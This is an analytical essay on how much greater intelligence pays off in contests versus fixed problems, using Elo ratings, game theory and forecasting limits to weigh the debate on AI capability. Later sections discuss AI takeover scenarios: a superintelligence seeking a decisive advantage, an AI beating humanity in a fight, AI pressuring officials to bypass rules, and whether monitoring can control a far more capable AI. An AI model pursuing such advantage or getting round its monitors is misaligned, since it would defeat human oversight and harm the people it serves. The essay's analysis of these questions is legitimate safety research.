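# Returns to intelligence in contests and in problems posed by nature

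## Fixed problems, thinking opponents and how skill is measured

An agent here is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Its returns to intelligence are how much more of the goal it achieves for a given improvement in its thinking, and its marginal returns are what it gains from the next small improvement. Marginal returns can be tiny even where thinking as a whole is worth a great deal. For example, a surgeon's knowledge saves lives, but one more hour of reading before a routine operation may change nothing.

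The returns to intelligence depend heavily on the task. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a careful child can learn to play it without error, and a genius can do no better than that child against a perfect player, because errorless play always ends in a draw. Designing a bridge is much harder. An engineer who understands more can save steel or span a wider river, but the problem does not get harder as the engineer improves, and at some point the design is so close to the best possible one that further thought saves almost nothing. In a chess match, an opponent who studies the player's games can adapt to the player's preparation. The player prepares an opening, the opponent finds its weak point in the records of earlier games, and the player, expecting this, brings a new one. How good the player's preparation has to be depends on how good the opponent's is, and the opponent can keep improving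 it.

*Saturation* is the point at which better thinking no longer noticeably improves the result. Noughts and crosses saturates almost at once, but larger games can saturate too. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs of many sizes to play Connect Four, in which players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. The programs improved steadily as their neural networks grew, until they played almost as well as a solver that never errs, and then stopped improving. Having an opponent is therefore not enough to keep the returns to better thinking high, because they also depend on what the opponent can do and how much room for improvement the game leaves.

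### Games against nature and games against people

A *problem posed by nature* is a task whose difficulty does not change in response to the solver's choices or skill. Decision theorists call such a task a "game against nature". Milnor (1951), in the RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature*, compared several decision rules for these games. LaValle (2020), in *Making a single decision*, models uncertainty as interference from a special decision maker called nature. The planner can either assign probabilities to nature's moves or assume the worst. Game theory applies when there are other players with conflicting goals.

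Problems posed by nature and contests against an opponent call for different thinking. Suppose a farmer can plant a risky crop that earns 100 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one, or a safe crop that earns 1 in either. If the chance of a dry season is better than one in a hundred, the risky crop earns more on average, and a better weather forecast is worth money. But if a rival picks the weather and gains whatever the farmer loses, the rival will pick a wet season, so the farmer should plant the safe crop.

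An *adaptive opponent* is an agent with conflicting goals that changes its behaviour in response to the other side's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry distinguishes acting "parametrically" on a passive world from acting on a world that tries to anticipate the action. Kicking a rock down a hill requires knowing the rock's mass and the slope, whereas kicking a person down the hill requires thinking about what the person expects and will do in return. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives two people playing chess as the archetype of such a situation.

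The Stanford entry also gives a numerical example. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five who cross the third. If nobody is chasing him, he should obviously take the safe bridge. The choice is harder if an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank. She can guard only one bridge, and she will certainly kill him if he crosses there. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning too, which points him to the cobras, and she can anticipate that as well.

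Philosophers and economists did not know how to solve such problems mathematically until the 1940s. The solution is to choose at random, with the right odds. Suppose the fugitive cares only about surviving and the pursuer only about stopping him. His best odds are then 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras, which give him about a 60% chance of surviving wherever she waits. She can hold him to that figure by waiting at the safe bridge 40% of the time, at the rocks 34% and at the cobras 26%. Game theorists call this figure the *value* of the game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value is the average result that each side can guarantee however well the other plays.

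If the fugitive reasons as though nobody were watching, he walks to the safe bridge, and a pursuer who understands him kills him every time. Learning to choose a bridge at random with the right odds raises his chance of survival from zero to 60%. After that he can gain only from her mistakes. If she always waits at the safe bridge and he knows it, he can cross under the rocks and survive 90% of the time, but only until she notices. His knowledge of her habits can lose its value when he uses it, because she can adapt, while what he learns about the rockfalls stays true after he has acted on it.

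### Better than before, better than a rival, better for everyone

People who discuss the returns to intelligence often confuse three kinds of gain. Suppose two engineering firms compete for a contract to build a bridge, and one finds a way to use 5% less steel. Its absolute performance has improved, because its new design is better than its old one by a measure that doesn't depend on the other firm. Its chance of beating its rival has also improved, perhaps by much more than 5%, because a small saving can decide the contract if the town picks the cheapest bid. The total benefit to everyone, which is what the firms, the town and the travellers gain minus what they spend, has risen by about the cost of the steel saved.

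If the rival finds the same saving, both firms still design better bridges than before and the town still pays less, but each firm's chance of winning the contract is back where it started. If the firms had spent the money on lobbying the town council instead, one of them might have improved its chances without designing a better bridge, and the firms and the town together would have been worse off by the cost of the lobbyists.

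In chess the separation is sharper still. Each game has one point to share out, so however well the two players think, their scores add up to the same amount. Two players who both study for a year may play far more accurate chess at the end of it and split their games exactly as before. (They may enjoy the chess more, and so may the spectators, but the score sheet has no column for that.)

The claim that a cleverer machine "would not gain much" could therefore mean that it would not build much better bridges, that it would not take many more contracts from its rivals, or that it would not make the world much richer. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

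### The Elo rating

The chance of beating a rival is the gain that chess players have learned to measure well. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Researchers who build game-playing programs now use it as a matter of course. Each player has a number, the Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the *expected score* between the players. This is the average number of points per game, with a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The formula is

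E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where E is a player's expected score and d is that player's rating minus the opponent's. An expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws; the formula does not distinguish them.

| Rating lead (d) | Ratio of strengths | Expected score (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.91 |
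| 800 | 100 | 0.99 |

The middle column comes from an older and simpler way to write the same thing, a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every player a positive number called a strength, and a player's expected score is that player's share of the two strengths. With strengths g₁ and g₂, the first player's expected score is

E = g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

so a player who is three times as strong as the opponent should score 3/4. To get from here to Elo, divide the top and the bottom by g₁, which gives 1 / (1 + g₂/g₁). Then define each player's rating r as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength. The ratio g₂/g₁ becomes 10^(−d/400), and the Elo formula appears. Elo is thus the Bradley–Terry model on a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply strength by ten and about 120 points double it. The choice of scale affects how progress looks. As Neumann and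 Gros point out, if a program's rating climbs in a straight line with the logarithm of its computing power, its strength is growing as a power of that computing power.

As a player's lead grows, each extra rating point adds less to their expected score. A player who moves from level with an opponent to 100 rating points ahead gains 0.14 points per game, while one who moves from 700 ahead to 800 gains less than 0.01. If the formula holds, a small improvement in skill helps mainly against *comparable rivals*, competitors close enough in skill that either has a real chance of winning.

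The central assumption of the Elo rating system, according to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), is transitivity, meaning that a single ranking predicts all the results. If Anna is rated 200 points above Boris, and Boris 200 above Clara, then Anna is 400 above Clara. The formula predicts that Anna will score an average of 0.76 per game against Boris, as will Boris against Clara, and that Anna will score 0.91 against Clara, even if the two have never played. Transitivity fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so no ranking predicts their results.

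Elo ratings also measure ability only relative to other players. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. For the same reason, if every player in a closed pool improved by the same amount, the ratings would not show it. Where a perfect player exists, researchers can use it as a fixed reference point. Jones did this for the board game Hex, on boards of up to nine by nine cells, by setting the rating of a program that plays perfectly to zero. Every other rating then showed how far a player fell short of perfect play.

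### Why the size of the returns matters

An agent has reason to improve its own thinking only while the improvement is worth the effort and resources it takes. For a student or a chess player, this is a simple trade-off. For AI, how long improvement stays worthwhile became a central question because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

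Whether that would happen depends on how much each round of improvement yields. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key quantity and illustrates them with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, a k of only 1.0006 doubled the neutron level every two minutes.

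If the corresponding number for thinking is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in Yudkowsky's term. Most interesting tasks would need exponentially more computing for each further improvement in performance, so w units of work on self-improvement would return only log(w). A million units would return about 14 (using natural logarithms), and putting those 14 back in would raise the return by roughly 0.00001. If the number is slightly above 1, AI systems would gradually add to world economic growth. If it is far above 1, a machine that could rewrite its own design would quickly become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky defends this last case, partly with evidence from human evolution.

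Yudkowsky's k concerns how much further thinking a given amount of thinking can produce. How much the extra thinking accomplishes in the world is a separate matter, but the two are connected. In his fizzle scenario, chip-makers stop building new factories partly because faster chips accomplish little more than the old ones, so nobody has enough reason to pay for them. Unlike a heap of uranium, an agent that chooses its investments will put its resources where the returns are highest and stop where they are poor.

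Rivals could change that calculation. A faster chip that solves no new engineering problem might still find eager buyers among traders who each need to be slightly quicker than the others. There are roughly three views on how far this point extends. The first is that rivalry keeps greater intelligence valuable because opponents adapt and improve, so being the better thinker remains an advantage long after fixed problems have yielded most of their gains. The second is that contests also stop rewarding intelligence, because many of them leave limited room for skill, with luck and resources deciding much of the rest, and because a player who already wins nearly every time has little left to win. The third is that contests do reward small advantages, sometimes enormously, but that they reward rank, so much of the winner's gain comes from the losers, and the rivals together may spend more on getting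 ahead than they get back.

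## The view that rivalry keeps greater intelligence valuable

Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario depends on many problems becoming harder very quickly as they grow. A delivery firm can find the shortest route through ten towns by comparing every possible route, but with a hundred towns there are too many routes for any computer to compare. If most of an intelligent agent's work is like this, a much better thinker can solve only slightly bigger problems than a worse one, and should gain only slightly more.

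The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to the design of AI. If designing a mind gets harder with the square of the mind's intelligence, Naam argued, then a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of two is 1.41, which is about 70% of two.)

The essayist Gwern disputes nearly every step of Naam's argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He points out that Naam's machine could copy itself and so have a successor 100% as intelligent. He also argues that people seldom need the shortest possible route. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the best possible length.

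That last example also shows why rivals matter to the argument. A firm with a route within 0.05% of the best has almost nothing left to save, and Gwern himself says that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computing. Better thinking stays valuable at that stage only if something makes tiny improvements worth having, as competition often does.

### Small advantages with large consequences

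Naam's argument also depends on the assumptions that a slightly better solution earns only a slightly greater reward and that slightly greater rewards add up to little in the long run. Gwern rejects both. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can become a billionaire. He also tells a parable in which two worms argue about whether a cleverer worm would be any use. One suggests that a worm that solved mazes twice as fast might get all the rotting food, not just twice as much.

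His example of a shipping company shows how competition can make a small saving more valuable. Suppose a company earns 100 and spends 97, so its profit is 3. If better route planning cuts its costs by 2, its profit rises by two thirds. Or it can keep its profit at 3 and charge 2% less than its rivals, which may win it many of their customers. A monopolist that earns 100 and spends 50 would save the same 2, but its profit would rise by only 4%, and it would have no rivals to take customers from. The saving matters more to the first company because competition has made its profits thin.

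In chess, a lead that looks modest in a single game can become overwhelming over a match. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, reached a peak rating of 2882. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, which is 476 points higher. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

or 94 points from every hundred games. But in a five-game match, Gwern calculates, Komodo would win about 99.8% of the time. Carlsen would have to win at least three of the five games, and a player who wins 6% of his games will do that only about once in 500 matches.

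The 99.8% is an approximation, because it treats every game as either won or lost. An expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of the games and draws the other 12%. Komodo would then never lose a match, and would draw one only if all five games were drawn, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

Draws can greatly affect the results of matches between strong programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 games against the program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none (Crowder 2018). Counting a draw as half a point, its average score was 0.64. Without draws, a player with that average would lose a quarter of its five-game matches. At the observed rates of wins and draws, AlphaZero would win 81% of them, tie 19% and lose none.

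The exact size of Komodo's rating lead over Carlsen is also uncertain, though nobody doubts that Komodo would win. Tournaments ban chess programs, as TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* notes, so the programs and Carlsen have earned their ratings largely from separate sets of games.

### How an edge builds up over many decisions

A match is a series of games, and a game is a series of decisions, so the same thing happens inside a single game. A simple model shows how. Suppose a contest consists of n decisions. On each one the better player gains an average edge of e over the opponent, but luck and misjudgement add a random error whose typical size (its standard deviation) is s. After n decisions the edges have added up to ne. The errors partly cancel, so their total has a typical size of only s√n. The better player wins if the edges and errors together come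 to more than zero, and the chance of that is

P = Φ(e√n / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the average.

| Number of decisions | e/s = 0.05 | e/s = 0.1 | e/s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 25 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the better player's edge is a tenth of the typical error, that player comes out ahead in only 54% of single decisions, but wins 84% of contests with 100 decisions and 98% of those with 400. Making a contest four times as long has the same effect as doubling the edge.

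Researchers can measure this kind of edge in chess, because a strong program can judge every move in a game. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes how Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) calculated how many moves in 125 years of professional tournaments matched Stockfish's choice. Even the best human players have a lot of room for improvement. Gwern quotes a book by the economist Tyler Cowen, who reports another person's measurements: top grandmasters are usually lucky to agree with the program Rybka on 55% of their moves. In Go, he reports, professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move. If one player cut that to 1.1 points, a difference no spectator would notice, the gain would add up to ten percentage points over a hundred moves.

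In the model, errors are independent, so bad luck on one decision tends to cancel good luck on another, but in practice errors are often related. A general who has misunderstood what the enemy wants will make the same mistake in every order, and giving more orders will not average it out. If all the error came from one such misunderstanding, a player with an edge of a tenth would win 54% of the time however long the contest lasted.

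The view also assumes that the more intelligent side's edge stays the same. An edge that comes from knowing the opponent's habits may not last, as with the fugitive and his pursuer. An edge from calculating further ahead is harder to take away, because the opponent has to learn to calculate better.

Finally, a contest may be too short for greater intelligence to make much difference. Commenting on the online essay *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a reader objects that when uncertainty is great, being cleverer helps only on average over a very long time, and might not help in a single limited contest such as a struggle for world domination. The reader compares this with forecasting the weather a year from now, where a brilliant person would hardly do better than anyone else. In the model, this is a case of large s. If the edge is only a hundredth of the typical error, the better player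 needs 10,000 decisions to reach an 84% chance of winning. The objection is a good reason not to expect a clever agent to win every gamble, but it is weaker when a struggle lasts for years, because the agent then makes a great many decisions and can correct its mistakes.

### The prize for getting ahead

The model takes the size of the prize as given. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes an argument that bears on how large the prize might be. He argues that agents with very different goals will often want to become more intelligent, because better decisions help with almost any goal. But he doesn't think they always will, because thinking takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life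 and then digests part of its own brain.

Some improvements in thinking are useful only if there is an opponent. Suppose a man believes there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. His beliefs are inconsistent, but this may never harm him if he lives alone on a farm. Now a bookmaker offers him two tickets at 55 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. He thinks both are bargains, so he buys them for $1.10 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The bookmaker can sell him the same pair every day until he makes his beliefs consistent.

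Bostrom uses bets of this kind to argue that an agent has little reason to make its beliefs perfectly consistent if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. But the example also supports the view that rivalry rewards intelligence, since a flaw that does no harm in dealing with nature becomes harmful once someone can profit from it. This effect is stronger when the agent can't refuse to take part, as when a country is invaded, than when it can, as when a bookmaker offers a farmer a bet.

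Bostrom expects an agent to value greater intelligence very highly when it has fairly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human. Being first might give it a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future of life on Earth and the use of resources in space as it wished. In a contest over $1,000, an improvement that raises an agent's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $10. If the prize is the whole future, the same improvement could be worth more to the agent than anything else it could spend its resources on.

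Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also consider a contest of this kind. The chapter "We'd Lose" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight. MIRI, the institute where they both work, uses chess programs in *The Problem* to explain what it would be like to face such an opponent. The piece describes Stockfish as relentless in pursuing its goal but very flexible about how it gets there, immediately making a new plan if the other player blocks the old one.

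Chess programs also show that an agent can dominate its opponents while being far from perfect, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues. A commenter on that essay describes composed chess problems, some a couple of hundred moves deep, that people can solve and programs cannot. Those positions hardly ever arise in actual games, so they don't help a grandmaster playing against Stockfish, which needs only to make fewer mistakes than its opponent.

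### Why rivals have to stay close

All of this shows that a lead over a rival can be very valuable. But each extra rating point is worth less as the lead grows, and the Elo formula gives the exact amount. One more point raises the expected score by

(ln 10 / 400) × E × (1 − E)

which is largest when E is one half, that is, when the two players are equal.

| Rating lead | Points lost per 100 games | Gain from ten more rating points |
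|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.06 |

Ten more rating points are therefore worth about 25 times as much to a player facing an equal as to a player 800 points ahead. They are also worth very little to a player 800 points behind, because the curve is symmetrical.

Recent chess programs are a good example. TechSpot gives modern Stockfish a rating of about 3653, which is 295 points above the Komodo of 2016. If the ratings are comparable, those 295 points would raise a program's expected score against that Komodo from 0.50 to 0.85. Against Carlsen at his peak, they would raise it only from 0.94 to 0.99. The improvement is the same in both cases, and it is worth seven times as much against the closer rival. (How much computing a program needs to gain those points is a separate matter, on which a post on the Princeton CITP blog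 finds diminishing returns in chess.)

Small edges add up over a long contest, so a player who is already ahead has even less to gain from a bigger lead. In a five-game match with no draws, Komodo would already beat Carlsen about 99.8% of the time, so Stockfish's extra 295 rating points could raise the chance of winning by at most 0.2 percentage points.

If rivals keep pace with each other, however, the return to further improvement need not shrink. After two equal players each gain 300 rating points, ten more would still raise either player's expected score by 1.4 percentage points. If one of them rests for a year while the other gains ten points a month, the expected score of the one who rested falls from 0.50 to 0.33. An engineer who rests for a year still has a bridge that carries as much traffic as before. This is the most convincing reason to think that rivalry keeps intelligence valuable,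 but it holds only while the rivals stay close, which they may or may not do in AI.

According to MIRI, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI offers this as evidence that AI will not stop at the human level. But if this account is right, the period in which a slightly better Go program won noticeably more games against professionals was also very short. Other cases may have been slower. In the comments on *The Problem*, one reader disputed the claim that AI usually passes through the human range very quickly, naming chess and essay writing among the exceptions, and someone conceded in reply that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic".

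A player far in the lead still has one reason to keep improving. With a lead of 800 rating points, it loses about one point in every hundred games, and another 100 rating points would cut that to a little over half a point. The difference would matter little in a chess tournament. But if losing once meant losing everything, as it might in the struggle Bostrom has in mind, half a percentage point could justify a great deal of effort.

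If the leader's rivals disappear altogether, it no longer needs greater intelligence to stay ahead of them. Bostrom notes that an agent with no serious rivals would not need technology whose only purpose was to keep up in an arms race. He still expects it to improve its technology and gather resources far beyond the Earth, even at steeply declining returns, because the effort needed to gather them would keep falling too. But the benefit of thinking better would then depend on how much the agent could still gain from solving problems posed by nature.

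## The view that contests also stop rewarding greater intelligence

Greater intelligence can stop helping in a contest even while a rival is still competing. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Some writers think many contests are partly like this, including the ones that matter most for AI.

Two pairs of computer scientists have made this case at length. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term planning for a company or a country. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that chess is a misleading example because few real tasks expose human weaknesses so badly. Both pairs base their case on luck, on resources that thinking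 can't replace, and on the help available to the weaker side. There is also an older argument from game theory that doesn't depend on any of these factors.

### Opponents with nothing to exploit

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, though few economists noticed until the 1940s. It covers games between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite number of strategies. In every such game, each side has a strategy, possibly a random one, that secures the value of the game against any opponent. In symbols,

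max_x min_y P(x, y) = min_y max_x P(x, y) = v

where x and y are the odds with which the two players choose among their strategies, P(x, y) is the first player's average payoff, and v is the value. The left side is the most that the first player can secure against the best possible reply. The middle expression is the lowest figure to which the second player can hold the first. Von Neumann showed that they are always equal. Game theorists call a strategy that secures the value an equilibrium strategy, and no opponent, however intelligent, can push a player who uses one below v.

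The children's game of matching pennies shows what this means. Anna and Boris each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Anna wins a dollar from Boris, and if they differ, he wins a dollar from her. Suppose Boris shows heads with probability q. Anna's average winnings are then 2q − 1 if she shows heads and 1 − 2q if she shows tails. If Boris simply tosses his coin, q is one half and Anna breaks even on average, however intelligent she is and however well she knows him. Her intelligence helps her only if Boris makes a mistake. For example, if he shows heads 60% of the time, she can win an average of 20 cents a round by always showing heads, until he notices.

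Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so a small book could list a sound move for each. A weaker player who looked up every move would never lose, however intelligent the opponent.

Playing safely keeps Boris from exploiting weak players. By flipping a coin, he breaks even against Anna, but he also breaks even against a fool who always shows tails. If the prize goes to whoever takes the most money from a room of careless players, Anna will win it.

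The usual reply is that real opponents are far from equilibrium. Chess has an equilibrium strategy, but nobody can write it out because there are more than 10^40 positions, so its existence doesn't help a grandmaster facing Stockfish. (Whether the best programs are now close to perfect play is a separate question.) The theorem also assumes that both players know every available move. If one army has radar and the other has never heard of it, the second army may find a perfect strategy for a game that leaves radar out. Finally, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be poor. The fugitive at the three bridges plays perfectly and still dies 40% of the time.

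Researchers can estimate how much is left to gain from greater intelligence by fixing a player's strategy, training new opponents only to beat it, and measuring how far they get above the value of the game. Greater intelligence still helps if each more capable opponent wins more, but not if they all stop at the value. In war or business nobody knows the value, but researchers could still check whether more capable attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

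### Luck and the limits of prediction

Chance limits what even a perfect player can gain. Suppose a coin toss settles 40% of contests and skill settles the rest. A player who wins every contest of skill then wins 60% of the total that way and half of the other 40% by luck, which makes 80%. If E is the player's expected score when skill alone decides, the overall chance of winning is

P = 0.2 + 0.6E

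The same formula shows that luck also makes each small improvement less valuable. Ten more rating points now add 0.9 percentage points to a player's expected score against an equally rated opponent, instead of 1.4.

Luck averages out over a longer contest, so a player who wins 80% of games wins 94% of five-game matches and over 99.9% of 25-game matches. But if one storm decides a war, the better general can lose because there are no further rounds for luck to average out.

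Barak and Edelman argue that luck matters more the further ahead someone plans. Weather forecasts have improved greatly, but their accuracy still falls sharply with time, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule. They expect the same in business and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another. They don't claim that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, but the mathematics of chaos explains why a much better forecaster may see only a little further. If the error in a forecast doubles every D days, starts at a and becomes intolerable at b, the forecast is useful for

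T = D × log₂(b/a)

days. The table assumes that errors double every two days.

| Starting error, as a share of the tolerable error | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 27 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting error extends a weather forecast by only about a week. If a general needed to know the weather three months ahead, the starting error would have to be so small that no realistic improvement in thinking would help.

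Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. People can judge a bridge design on its merits before anyone builds it, but a ten-year strategy works only if the company follows it to the end. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has checked the replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such elaborate plans would work for a company, where too much would happen that the planner had not foreseen.

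Barak and Edelman support this with figures from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for men in different occupations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

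This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Medical schools choose students largely by exam results, while company boards also want people who can sell, negotiate and inspire, so the averages partly reflect how each profession recruits. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 on the army's scale in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, as one would expect if intelligence did help. Barak and Edelman do point out that companies, given how much they pay chief executives, would probably already be hiring cleverer ones if that worked. But this argument concerns differences among people, and an AI might be much further from the best of them than they are from one another.

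An agent can also do well without seeing far ahead. A sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still beat a rival by adjusting the sails faster. Some distant goals also involve little unpredictability. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gives the example of the mathematician Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Another commenter objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a large advantage.

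Kapoor and Narayanan think trained people already forecast political events with close to what they call "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. They expect AI to have no great advantage in such forecasting or in persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since tested AI at forecasting and persuasion.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, accepts that such a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had reached the limit, and someone in 2010 might have thought the same of the best individual forecasters. Teams with better tools later surpassed those forecasters. The group concedes, however, that forecasting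 may be closer to its maximum than most fields. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that they never meant the limit was a fixed number. They say that better polls reduce the error, and that AI research on forecasting may too, but that a trained team with simple tools can then use nearly all the available information.

Experiments could settle much of this. If luck decides 40% of contests, the better player will win at most about 80% of them, however large the skill gap. Barak and Edelman call for experiments that compare larger and smaller AI models trained on tasks with added noise. If the larger models' advantage disappeared as the noise and the planning horizon grew, that would support their view.

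### Money, force, information, authority and time

A player may understand a contest perfectly and still lack the means to win it. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a superintelligent chess player that starts with only its king and pawns and loses easily to an inexperienced person with a full set of pieces. Experiments would be needed to find out how many pieces a strong player can give away and still win, but there is clearly some handicap that no amount of skill can overcome.

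Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about Newton. They think he achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was cleverer.

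A simple model shows how much a shortage of resources can matter. Suppose two companies compete for a contract, and each one's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A company's strength is its amount of good analysis to the power 0.3, multiplied by its capital to the power 0.7. If the rival has five times as much capital and the same amount of analysis, the poorer company wins 24% of the contracts. It wins 39% with ten times as much analysis as the rival, and 56% with a hundred times as much. The exponents are invented, but whenever analysis has a small exponent, a company needs an enormous lead in it to make up for a moderate lack of capital. A company that lacks a licence required for bidding can't win the contract, however much analysis it does.

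Information and time can be just as hard to replace. A chess program can look many moves ahead because it sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move does, but *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that people make most real decisions with limited information. Getting more information often takes time. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after about three hours of self-play, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which date back some 20 years and have had to go through slow field trials. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar delays wherever AI must learn from experiments on people, such as drug trials or new economic policies, because societies probably won't allow many more such experiments.

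The opposing side answers that a skilled agent can acquire what it lacks. If a poorer company's capital grows by 10% a year and its rival's by 5%, the poorer company will close a fivefold gap in about 35 years. At 50% a year, it will take less than five. AI Futures Project also expects companies with superintelligent AI to use it to get past obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. As for time, it notes that teenagers can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so two decades of trials may mainly show how inefficiently today's AI learns.

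This reply is strong when resources are for sale and the contest is long, but weaker when the people who control a resource can refuse to give it up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect an AI system to get control of important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. They also think many limits on its power should lie outside the system, where improving its design would not remove them. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

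To test whether a lack of resources is a temporary or lasting limit on abler agents, researchers could give agents of different ability the same small budget and follow them for a long time. The limit would be temporary if the abler agents kept increasing their share of the money, information and authority, and lasting if their shares soon levelled off.

### Tools and allies for the weaker side

Barak and Edelman think it is a mistake to compare an AI with unaided people, because a country or company can use any help it can get, unlike a person playing chess against a program, who may not consult another program. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They argue that most of the advantage of AI would come from work that both firms could buy.

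The human leader would not need to be able to invent the advisers' plans, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. The weaker side may also be able to copy parts of a stronger system. For example, Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, and later versions of Stockfish beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

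Kapoor and Narayanan go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, except in areas such as chess where speed is decisive. They argue that in computer security, good tools often favour the defender, who can find and repair a system's weaknesses before an attacker finds them. An essay on their site in May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, qualifies this by adding that companies may take years to adopt a new technology, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for them.

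Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human members no longer contributed anything. If company strategy turned out the same way, a human chief executive would do best to follow whatever the AI suggested.

The weaker side would then have to trust its helper. AI Futures Project thinks that monitoring and similar controls can work while AI is near the human level, but not against something far more capable. It compares the problem to defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A spy agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its employees are working for the enemy, and a country that relies on AI to defend against AI might have the same worry about its defenders.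 Even a loyal helper can make mistakes. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with the opposing camp, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expected AI systems to stay unsuitable for work that demands high assurance until at least 2029, unless much stronger AI emerged first. Unreliable AI would also hamper an attacker, though an attacker who can try many times can tolerate more failures.

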